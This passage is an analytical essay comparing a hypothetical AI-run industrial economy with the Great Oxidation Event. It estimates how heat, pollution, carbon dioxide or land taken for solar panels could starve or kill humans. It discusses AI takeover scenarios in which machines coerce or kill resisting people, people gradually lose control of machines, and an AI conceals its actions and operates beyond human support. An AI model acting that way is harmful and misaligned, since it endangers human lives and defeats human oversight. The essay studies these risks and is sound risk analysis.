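Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's idealised case, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 units of heat per unit of electricity. Real panels do less well. Suppose that a panel turns 20 percent of the light into electricity and reflects 10 percent, and that the ground beneath reflects 20 percent. The extra heat per unit of electricity is then

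(20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5 units.

Over pale desert that reflects 35 percent, the answer is 1.25, which is half as much as fusion but no better than beamed power.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, over 300 times present energy use. If the panels added 0.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, they would warm the Earth by a little under 2°C according to the formula, or perhaps 5°C with feedbacks. Farming would have ended before then because the panels would have taken its land.

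Heat is a problem for machines too. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that essentially all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and that the temperature its chips can tolerate limits how fast it can shed that heat. Suppose air at 25°C cools a chip running at 80°C, a gap of 55 degrees. If the air warms by 12°C, the gap shrinks to 43 degrees and the cooling system has to move about 28 percent more air. This costs money but doesn't stop the computer. A human body is only about 37°C, so the gap is much smaller, and in very hot, humid air the body can't shed its own heat at all.

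An equation from Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. In their model of a civilisation that warms its own planet, the rate of loss from warming is proportional to

(warming ÷ tolerance)².

In the simulations, human civilisation can tolerate 5°C of warming, so 12°C gives a climate damage term of (12/5)², or about 5.8. If machines could tolerate 50°C, an invented figure, the same warming would give 0.06, about a hundredth as much. On many of the simulated planets, climate damage cut the civilisation's growth short. With machines, it would do so much later.

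Unlike oxygen, heat continuously escapes into space, and it escapes faster as the planet warms, so steady energy use leads to a steady temperature. If the machines stopped, the Earth would cool again, though the oceans would delay this. Machines in orbit would release their heat into space instead of on Earth. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* reports that SpaceX has applied to launch a million computing satellites, adding 100 billion watts of computing capacity a year.

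### Toxic waste and carbon dioxide

Critch and Tsimerman don't name the toxic pollutant in their scenario. For a gas to build up worldwide, it has to last, because once levels are steady

amount in the air = amount released per year × average lifetime in years.

The emissions needed to keep a toxic gas at harmful levels worldwide depend on how long the gas stays in the air. A hypothetical gas slightly heavier than carbon dioxide might harm people at 10 parts per million, which would amount to about 90 billion tonnes in the atmosphere. If the gas lasts a century, industry can maintain that level by releasing 0.9 billion tonnes a year, about a fortieth of the energy industry's current carbon dioxide emissions. If it lasts a week, industry has to release 4,700 billion tonnes a year, over a hundred times today's carbon dioxide emissions. Many toxic industrial gases, such as sulfur dioxide, wash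 out of the air within days, so although they can kill people nearby, they could hardly build up to harmful levels worldwide.

Metals don't break down, but their supply is limited. The solar panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion* contain lead and last only a year, because light, short-lived panels let the system grow faster. Covering all land with them would take 361 million tonnes of lead. If the machines threw away every panel, they would use up the roughly 2 billion tonnes in known deposits within six years. Spreading that lead evenly through the top 10 centimetres of the world's soil would add about 100 milligrams per kilogram. US regulators investigate residential soil when it contains 200 milligrams per kilogram. Many places would end up well above the average, but lead alone would not make all land unlivable.

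Some pollution would also hurt machines. Acid gases corrode circuits, and chip factories need far cleaner air and water than people do. But the factories can filter their own supplies without cleaning anything outside.

Carbon dioxide is a better candidate because it lasts, does machines no direct harm, and is already being emitted about twice as fast as oceans and plants take it up. The carbon dioxide from burning fuel is much more dangerous than the loss of oxygen. In a high-emissions scenario that Keeling and colleagues describe, carbon dioxide peaks at about 1,200 parts per million and the Earth warms by 5.2°C, while oxygen falls by less than 1 percent.

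The upper limit on warming depends on how much coal machines could mine. The coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate contain about 16 trillion tonnes of carbon. If all of it were burned and half the carbon stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would reach about 4,000 parts per million, nearly four doublings from the pre-industrial level of 277. At 2.5 to 3°C per doubling, the Earth would warm by roughly 10 to 12°C, close to the level at which much of it becomes uninhabitable for mammals. The carbon dioxide concentration would also be close to 5,000 parts per million, a common workplace exposure limit for an eight-hour day. But proven coal reserves are about a twentieth of the coal in that estimate. Keeling and colleagues put the ultimate limit on fuel lower, and burning that amount would warm the Earth by about 6 or 7°C.

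Competition could push machines towards this outcome. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year for an automated economy that uses fossil fuels and 0.48 for one that runs on solar electricity. Over five years the first grows about 300-fold and the second 11-fold:

e^(1.15 × 5) ≈ 314
e^(0.48 × 5) ≈ 11

Firms that burned coal would have a large advantage for as long as the coal lasted. Binder expects climate damage to limit fossil fuel use before the supply does, but that would happen only if someone had the power to restrain the firms.

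### Land and sunlight

Machines might outbid farmers for land, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, because solar panels can supply far more energy per square metre than crops. Panels covering all land would supply about 40 watts per square metre on average. A wheat field yielding 3.5 tonnes per hectare stores about 0.17 watts per square metre as food energy, less than a two-hundredth as much.

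Machines could start with land that nobody farms. The world has roughly 28 million square kilometres of desert and other barren ground, not counting ice. At 40 watts per square metre it would supply

28 × 10¹² m² × 40 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ watts,

about 60 times present energy use. An energy system that doubled every year would need almost six years to fill that land. Farmland and pasture cover another 48 million square kilometres, and filling those as well would bring the supply to about 160 times present use. That is only 1.4 doublings more, or about 17 months. With a doubling time of two years, which is closer to Binder's estimate for an electrified economy, it would take just under three years. Farmers could therefore see little loss of land until shortly before they lost nearly all of it.

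Panels in real solar farms are spaced apart, which can cut the power per square metre to about a quarter, so the deserts would fill two doublings sooner. But materials could slow the expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says the system needs 884 million tonnes of copper for every 10¹⁵ watts, and that known resources are 1,500 million tonnes. On these figures, copper would run out at 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, with a little over a quarter of the land covered, though the paper says it would run short only once panels covered most land. Further growth would need a substitute such as aluminium.

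Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate slower growth, with AI's energy demand rising by 15 percent a year and all other energy demand by 2 percent. In the simulation, solar panels still cover the Earth's land by about 2100. The model leaves out agriculture, so it cannot show what people would eat or whether they would allow this to happen.

Feeding everyone would take very little of such an economy's land or energy. Eight billion people need about 10¹² watts of food energy, which wheat could supply from about 6 million square kilometres, or 4 percent of the world's land. The machines could also make food from electricity, and even if they wasted 90 percent of the energy, this would use less than 0.2 percent of what panels on all land would supply. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy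 that had filled the deserts with panels would probably produce far more than that. People would starve only if, as in that scenario, they could neither pay for food nor make anyone reserve land for it.

Fresh water presents a similar problem. Removing the heat from 64 times present energy use by evaporation would take about 15,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than a third of the flow of all the world's rivers. Machines could use air or seawater instead, but river water might be cheaper.

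### The strongest candidate

Land loss is the strongest candidate because machines gain from it and only the supply of land and materials limits it. Each of the other candidates either has a physical limit that would stop it or would be avoided by using a common source of energy.

| Candidate | Effect on machines | Main limit | Waste or taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen loss | Mostly harmless | Fuel runs out after a loss of about 4% | Side effect of burning |
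| Waste heat | Cooling costs more | Small if power comes from panels on the ground | Waste |
| Toxic pollution | Depends on the substance | Most gases don't last, and metals are scarce | Waste |
| Carbon dioxide | Harmless apart from the warming | Supply of coal that machines can mine | Waste |
| Loss of farmland | Beneficial | Supply of land and materials | Taking |

The ranking depends on where the machines get their energy. If they burned coal, the main danger would be carbon dioxide, and if they used fusion or beamed power, it would be heat. *The AI Industrial Explosion* favours solar panels because fossil fuels are finite and emit carbon dioxide, large fission plants are slow to build, and fusion remains speculative. If the panels were on the ground, farmland would disappear under them before waste heat became the larger threat.

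Losing farmland this way would resemble the habitat conversion that has eliminated many species, such as the snail that died out when people pumped its lake dry. Of the five candidates, only carbon dioxide shares most of oxygen's features. It is a lasting waste gas that harms others more than its producer, and it builds up once it is produced faster than its sinks can absorb it. But machines that burned coal would eventually run out of coal, while cyanobacteria could always split more water.

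## Which differences between microbes, machines and humans weaken or strengthen the comparison?

Foresight, resistance and human control over machines make extinction less likely than the Great Oxidation Event alone would suggest. Speed and the fact that humans are a single species make it more likely. Other differences, such as the size of a microbe, don't affect the comparison.

### How philosophers judge analogies

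An argument from analogy concludes that something true of a known case is also true of a new case that resembles it. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

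The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the features shared by two cases must be causally connected to the outcome, and that the new case must not lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. In Hesse's view, this analogy failed when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids behave.

Paul Bartha's more flexible 2010 version starts by explaining how the outcome came about in the known case. The critic then looks for a "critical disanalogy", a feature that helped produce the outcome in that case but is missing from the new one. Which features are critical depends on the conclusion, so the same difference can defeat one argument without affecting another.

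A closer resemblance can make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that they might live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But because cold makes life harder, the comparison supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today.

If oxygen did wipe out some anaerobes, it did so because cyanobacteria gained from the photosynthesis that released it, oxygen built up faster than its sinks removed it, cyanobacteria tolerated it better than their neighbours did, and those neighbours could neither stop nor escape it. Most of the important differences between microbes and people concern the ability to stop or escape the harm.

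The encyclopedia also distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth investigating from those that make it more probable. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis. Susan Stebbing later found this reasonable because the conclusion was so modest, but John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets' other properties. The possibility claim is similarly modest, but Mill's objection applies much more strongly to the likelihood claim, since nobody has yet observed an AI economy of the kind it describes.

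In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' equations for populations and ecosystems. Hesse's and Bartha's standards apply here too, because an equation for competing species is informative about competing AI systems only if the same causes drive both.

### Foresight and intent

Cyanobacteria could not predict what oxygen would do to their neighbours, but an AI that plans solar farms could work out that people will starve if solar farms replace every field. If it goes ahead anyway, the deaths may no longer count as "without intent".

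Philosophers have long distinguished between harm that someone intends and harm that they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One intends to kill civilians in order to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target, foreseeing but not intending the deaths of the same number of civilians nearby.

A simple test is whether the plan would fail if the victims survived. Only the first pilot's plan would fail. An AI that wants farmland for solar panels would lose nothing if the farmers found food elsewhere, so by this test it foresees their deaths without intending them. The philosopher Warren Quinn asked a slightly different question, whether the plan works by deliberately involving the victims. The solar plan uses the land but not the people, so Quinn's test gives the same result.

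The distinction can be hard to apply. Some harms are so close to the means that separating the two seems artificial, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution to this "problem of closeness". Ordinary usage is also an unreliable guide. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. If an AI knowingly starved people, many would call it intentional, but that might only reflect their disapproval.

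Extinction can be unintended and still be a terrible wrong. The doctrine of double effect allows a foreseen harm only if the benefit is large enough to justify it, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. An economy that let billions starve for slightly cheaper electricity would fail both conditions. This doesn't affect the possibility claim, which requires only that the extinction be unintended.

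Foresight matters more for the likelihood claim, because an agent that foresees harm can avoid it. But it needs a reason to do so. In simplified form, it will avoid the harm if

w × H + P > C,

where H is the harm to others, w is the weight the agent gives to them, P is the penalty it expects for causing the harm and C is the cost of avoiding it. If w and P are both zero, foresight makes no difference and the AI will behave as the cyanobacteria did. But w does not have to be large. If the harm is 1,000 units and avoiding it costs 10, any weight above 1 percent is enough.

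The cost of feeding people might be low for a large machine economy. Making everyone's food from electricity would take only about 1 percent of what solar panels on the world's deserts could supply, even with 90 percent waste. Suppose that one group of firms spends 1 percent of its output on this, that a rival group spends nothing, and that the rivals double in size every year. After ten years the generous group would be smaller than its rivals by

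1 − e^(−0.01 × ln 2 × 10) ≈ 7 percent.

Firms that burned coal could outgrow solar-powered ones nearly thirtyfold in five years, so competition would push much harder towards burning coal than towards letting people starve. However, each firm would still prefer that another paid to feed people. It is unsettled whether AI systems could agree to share the cost, or whether governments could make them.

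Intelligence does not guarantee good foresight either. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, and that even a well-aligned AI would inherit this weakness. The soil bacteria that kill their own populations with acid are a partial counterexample, since they have no intelligence. But Klotz's main point is fair, because humans foresaw climate change decades ago and still emit more carbon dioxide than oceans and plants can absorb.

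### Fighting back

Anaerobes could not attack cyanobacteria. People can sabotage machines, pass laws and go to war, and they could do so long before food or clean air ran out. This makes human extinction less likely and makes it harder to see how it could happen without hostility.

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, most people die of hunger, but the story also depends on the machines killing rebels "as pests". Solar panels aren't poisonous, so hungry people could tear them out and plant potatoes unless the machines kept them off the land.

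Machines could keep people off farmland covered with solar panels without directly killing anyone, for instance by building walls, but the people outside would still starve. Losing farmland could therefore drive humans extinct without any intent to kill. Keeping people out would still require deliberate coercion, which cyanobacteria never needed. Many people would call that hostile, even if the machines were only protecting their panels.

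The killings could matter more than the scenario suggests. If the rebels would have won back enough land to feed everyone, then killing them helped cause the later starvation, and the extinction might count as intentional under Critch and Tsimerman's rule.

Waste that spreads through the air fits the oxygen comparison better, because nobody has to guard it. But people who wanted to stop the emissions would have to shut down power stations, and machines that relied on them would have a reason to defend them. Resistance could therefore give indifferent machines a motive for violence. That would add to the risk of deliberate killing, which the oxygen comparison doesn't cover.

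Resistance is likely to work best early, when machines still depend on human workers and suppliers. But the harm is least visible then, and in Critch's production web scenario goods are cheap at first, so people might see little reason to resist.

### Would machines need a living planet?

James Lovelock returned to Gaia in *Novacene* (2019), arguing that intelligent machines would protect life out of self-interest. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and living things help keep the Earth cool. Machines, which Lovelock called cyborgs, would also suffer if the planet overheated. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from the book published in Nautilus, he concludes that humans and machines will not go to war because they need each other, and that "Gaia will keep the peace".

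In The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia's Fever*, he also warns of a more immediate danger. An asteroid or a volcano could destroy so much life that the survivors could not restore the old climate, and the planet would quickly become too hot for life. Keeping the planet cool would be a safety measure against such accidents.

Lovelock's argument has several gaps, but if he is right, machines have a reason to stop before they destroy the biosphere. That would be a critical difference from cyanobacteria, which could not restrain themselves for the sake of the climate.

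One difference is the timescale. The Sun brightens by only about 1 percent every 100 million years, so this brightening would hardly affect decisions in the next century. Lovelock partly conceded this in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*. He expected machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, a speed at which a century would feel like a million years. The time left before the Sun overheats the Earth would therefore seem an eternity to them, he said, and they might not worry about it.

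Machines may not need living things to cool the planet either. Lovelock thought they would probably also use other kinds of geoengineering, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. Reflecting about 1.5 percent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. An economy large enough to cover continents with solar panels could probably do that. Lovelock wrote that machines would need the living world "initially at least", which leaves open whether they would still need it later.

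The most serious gap is that the living things that cool the planet are mainly forests and algae, which machines could preserve without keeping any humans. Lovelock did imagine that machines might keep people on display, as people keep plants at Kew Gardens in London. A collection of a few thousand people might save the species, but the machines would keep it out of curiosity or affection, not because they needed a cool planet.

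His argument gives some grounds to expect that machines would not cover all farmland. If they relied on land plants to regulate the climate, they would have a reason to leave large areas uncovered, and people might find food there. But they could rely on algae in the sea instead and cover the land.

### Do powerful species usually leave others alone?

A more general reason for hope is that species with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out. They often end up in one of three relationships:

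- In mutualism, each helps the other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt among their herds, where the wolves catch rodents more easily and leave the young monkeys alone.
- In avoidance, each keeps out of the other's way because a fight would cost more than it is worth. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but nobody has tried to exterminate jellyfish.
- In indifference, one species barely affects the other. Most people never think about plankton.

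On this view, an AI that does not share human goals would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would not change the odds, because it makes cooperation, avoidance and destruction all easier.

The last step is doubtful, because a fall in the cost of destruction matters more when there is something to gain from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of land is worth 10 units to a group of machines, that driving people off it costs 20, and that leaving them there and working around them costs 4. Driving them off would lose 10 units, so the machines work around them. If better technology cuts both costs to a tenth, working around people still costs 0.4, but driving them off now brings a net gain of 8, so the machines drive them off.

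The number of peaceful relationships between species is also misleading. Most pairs of species never meet or don't need the same resources, so their coexistence is little evidence about an AI economy that competes with people for the land they live on. Cases in which a fast-growing species takes over another's habitat are a fairer comparison. When people drain a marsh or clear a rainforest, they are usually indifferent to the species that live there. Even so, most of those species have survived so far, partly because people have not yet taken all of their habitat.

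Mutualism would last only as long as people had something to offer. Human labour might be useful for a while, as horses were to farmers before tractors. Horses became much rarer once engines were cheaper, but they didn't die out, because people kept some for sport and companionship. Humans could survive similarly if machines valued them for their own sake.

The coexistence argument therefore gives some reason to doubt the likelihood claim, because a powerful newcomer does not always eliminate its neighbours. But the argument is least reassuring about land, the resource that machines and people would be most likely to compete for.

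### Decades instead of millions of years

Microbes had an enormous number of generations to adapt to oxygen. An AI economy could change the Earth within decades, about one human generation, so people would have no time to evolve a tolerance for heat or polluted air.

Humans mostly adapt by changing their technology and behaviour, which is much faster than evolution. They can move, breed new crops or build shelters within a few years. The growth of the machines should therefore be compared with the time people need to respond. Suppose people notice the danger when panels cover 1 percent of the world's usable land, and take five years to agree on and enforce a limit. The table shows how much land the panels would cover by then.

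| Time for the area of panels to double | Share of land covered after five years |
|---|---|
| One year | 32% |
| Two years | 6% |
| Three years | 3% |
| Ten years | 1.4% |

The delay hardly matters when growth is slow, but with yearly doubling, people would lose a third of the land before their limit took effect, and the rest within another two years if the limit failed.

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario needs growth at least that fast. In 2027 robots make up about 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities, and soon after 2030 they greatly outnumber people. To draw level with people, their numbers would have to grow by a factor of

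98 ÷ 2 = 49,

which takes about 5.6 doublings. Fitting these into three years would require a doubling about every six months. At the recent pace of robot production, which has doubled about every three years, it would take 17 years. This does not rule out the scenario, since automated factories could speed up production, but it shows how much faster than recent growth the story has to be.

Speed can also make a threat easier to notice. Each generation may accept a slow decline as normal, whereas people would protest if food prices doubled every year. AI could help them respond by designing new crops or cheap factories for making food. But this would help only people who could still pay for the results or control the machines.

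Rapid change could also bring several problems at once. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that some of the worst mass extinctions probably resulted from several stresses that worsened one another, some of them over thousands of years. People in an AI economy might face lost farmland, rising heat and failing governments within a single lifetime. Speed makes extinction more likely, mainly because it gives institutions less time to act.

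### What would a refuge for humans require?

Anaerobes survived the rise of oxygen because some of them lived where it did not reach. Their survival is limited evidence about whether humans would survive a comparable change, because anaerobes are a huge group of species and humans are only one. The right counterpart to humanity is a single species of anaerobe, and nobody knows how many such species died out.

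Klotz's comparison has a similar problem, because it compares one species with whole groups of species. He contrasts the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed with about 3 billion years for cyanobacteria and 450 million for horseshoe crabs, but individual species within those groups have come and gone. Comparing humans with the typical lifespan of one species would be fairer, and would make 300,000 years look much less brief.

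Humans are unusually hard to wipe out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a complete case for extinction has to explain why people could not stop the process, survive it, adapt to it or recover from it. Evidence for one part does not establish the others. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and defeat every attempt to respond. He calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

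He also finds it implausible that pollution, soil erosion and resource depletion would directly cause extinction. However, he was judging the effects of human activity, and an AI economy could be hundreds of times larger. In his review, he says an AI indifferent to human survival could cause extinction by transforming the Earth's environment.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, looked for ways in which AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any scenario to amount to a conclusive threat. It then examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave

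8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team still found that AI could, in principle, cause extinction with engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases. But it would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer concludes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident".

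This is less reassuring about by-product harm than it sounds. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, so its scenarios naturally involve intent. Losing farmland to machines was not one of the three threats it studied. Its greenhouse gas scenario might not require a plan. A few hundred million tonnes of certain long-lasting gases would make the Earth uninhabitable, which is less than the mass of plastic made each year. Industry already leaks small amounts of these gases, and a vastly larger economy with no emission rules might eventually release a dangerous amount through neglect.

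A refuge from land loss could be very small. If wheat from 6 million square kilometres could feed 8 billion people, then 5,000 people would need

6,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 4 square kilometres.

Survivors would need extra land to allow for bad harvests, but an island or a remote valley might be enough. For humans to die out, the machines would have to take or ruin nearly every such place, including land hardly worth the effort. Losing most farmland could kill billions of people without causing extinction.

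A refuge would not need a large share of the world's species either. The EcoResilience Initiative, a conservation group, estimates that about 7,500 to 81,500 species, less than 1 percent of the total, could provide the natural services people need for bare survival. It multiplied the number of species needed in each type of habitat by the number of habitat types, which it puts at 85 to 500. The group acknowledges that it left out some services and that some species could provide several. The estimate assumes that people would protect the species they rely on, which they could do only if they still controlled the land.

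Lasting for a long time would be harder than finding a place. The Existential Risk Observatory, in a reply to RAND, points out that an AI that had permanently taken control would be in no hurry. Its reply concerns deliberate killing, but an economy that kept expanding would also have plenty of time to reach the remaining refuges. Suppose a refuge has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving a century is

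0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent,

and its chance of surviving a thousand years is only about 0.004 percent. People would therefore need either to make their refuges much safer or to regain control of more land.

Having many refuges helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of ten refuges has a 70 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail independently is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But a single cause might destroy all of them. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, the total risk rises to

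0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 22 percent.

An economy that spreads everywhere, or heats the whole planet, is such a shared cause. Refuges therefore protect well against harm that varies from place to place, such as local pollution, but less well against extreme global warming. With moderate warming, people could move towards the poles, as Vermeer suggests. If the whole planet became too hot, they would need sealed, cooled shelters with their own power, and a shelter that depended on machines for spare parts would offer little protection.

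### Machines that people build

People build and own AI systems and decide how they work, which gives them means of prevention that anaerobes never had against cyanobacteria. People can refuse to build a dangerous machine, program machines to protect humans, or switch a machine off while it still depends on people.

Software also makes corrections easier to spread. A useful mutation spreads through a bacterial population over generations, whereas a company can update millions of machines overnight. But a fault can spread the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if important institutions share the same AI models, their failures may coincide. A common design gives people more control when it works well, but it removes a safeguard if the design fails.

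People could also lose control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of any real influence over the future and of any realistic way to regain it. Handing tasks to machines is not enough to cause this if people can still overrule or replace the machines. It would happen if each step seemed harmless and nobody kept the ability to reverse all the steps.

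In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, much of this loss results from changes in the law. Some countries ban people from owning sufficiently intelligent robots because they regard it as slavery, and robots later join the workforce as legal persons. People could refuse either step, and companies that profit from owning robots would have a strong reason to oppose both.

Critch and Tsimerman also do not explain why people in their scenario starve when its robots have promised to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. By then the robots produce and buy most of what the world makes, so their earnings should be more than enough to feed everyone. For people to starve, the robots would have to break their promise, or the charities would have to spend the money on something other than human survival. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave solutions out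 of their paper, but they believe that many exist if people are attentive and cooperative enough to use them.

As long as it lasts, human control is a critical difference between AI economies and past life-driven extinctions. It considerably weakens the claim that a similar outcome is likely, though rivalry between companies and countries could make people reluctant to use that control.

The table applies the possibility claim to humans in particular, by asking whether an AI economy could wipe them out without hostile intent.

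| Difference from the oxygen case | Possibility claim, applied to humans | Likelihood claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can foresee harm | Neutral | Weakens | Foreseen harm can be unintended, but even slight concern for people could prevent it |
| People can fight back | Weakens | Weakens | People might stop the process, and keeping them off the land takes force |
| Machines might want a cool planet | Neutral | Neutral | They could cool it without humans |
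| Machines could cooperate with people or avoid them | Neutral | Weakens slightly | Coexistence is common, but less so when both sides want the same land |
| Change could take decades | Neutral | Strengthens | Institutions have less time to respond |
| Humans are one species | Strengthens | Strengthens | No related species would carry on if humans died out |
| People live almost everywhere and can build refuges | Neutral | Weakens | A few thousand survivors could be enough |
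| People design and own the machines | Neutral | Weakens | People can prevent the harm while they keep control |
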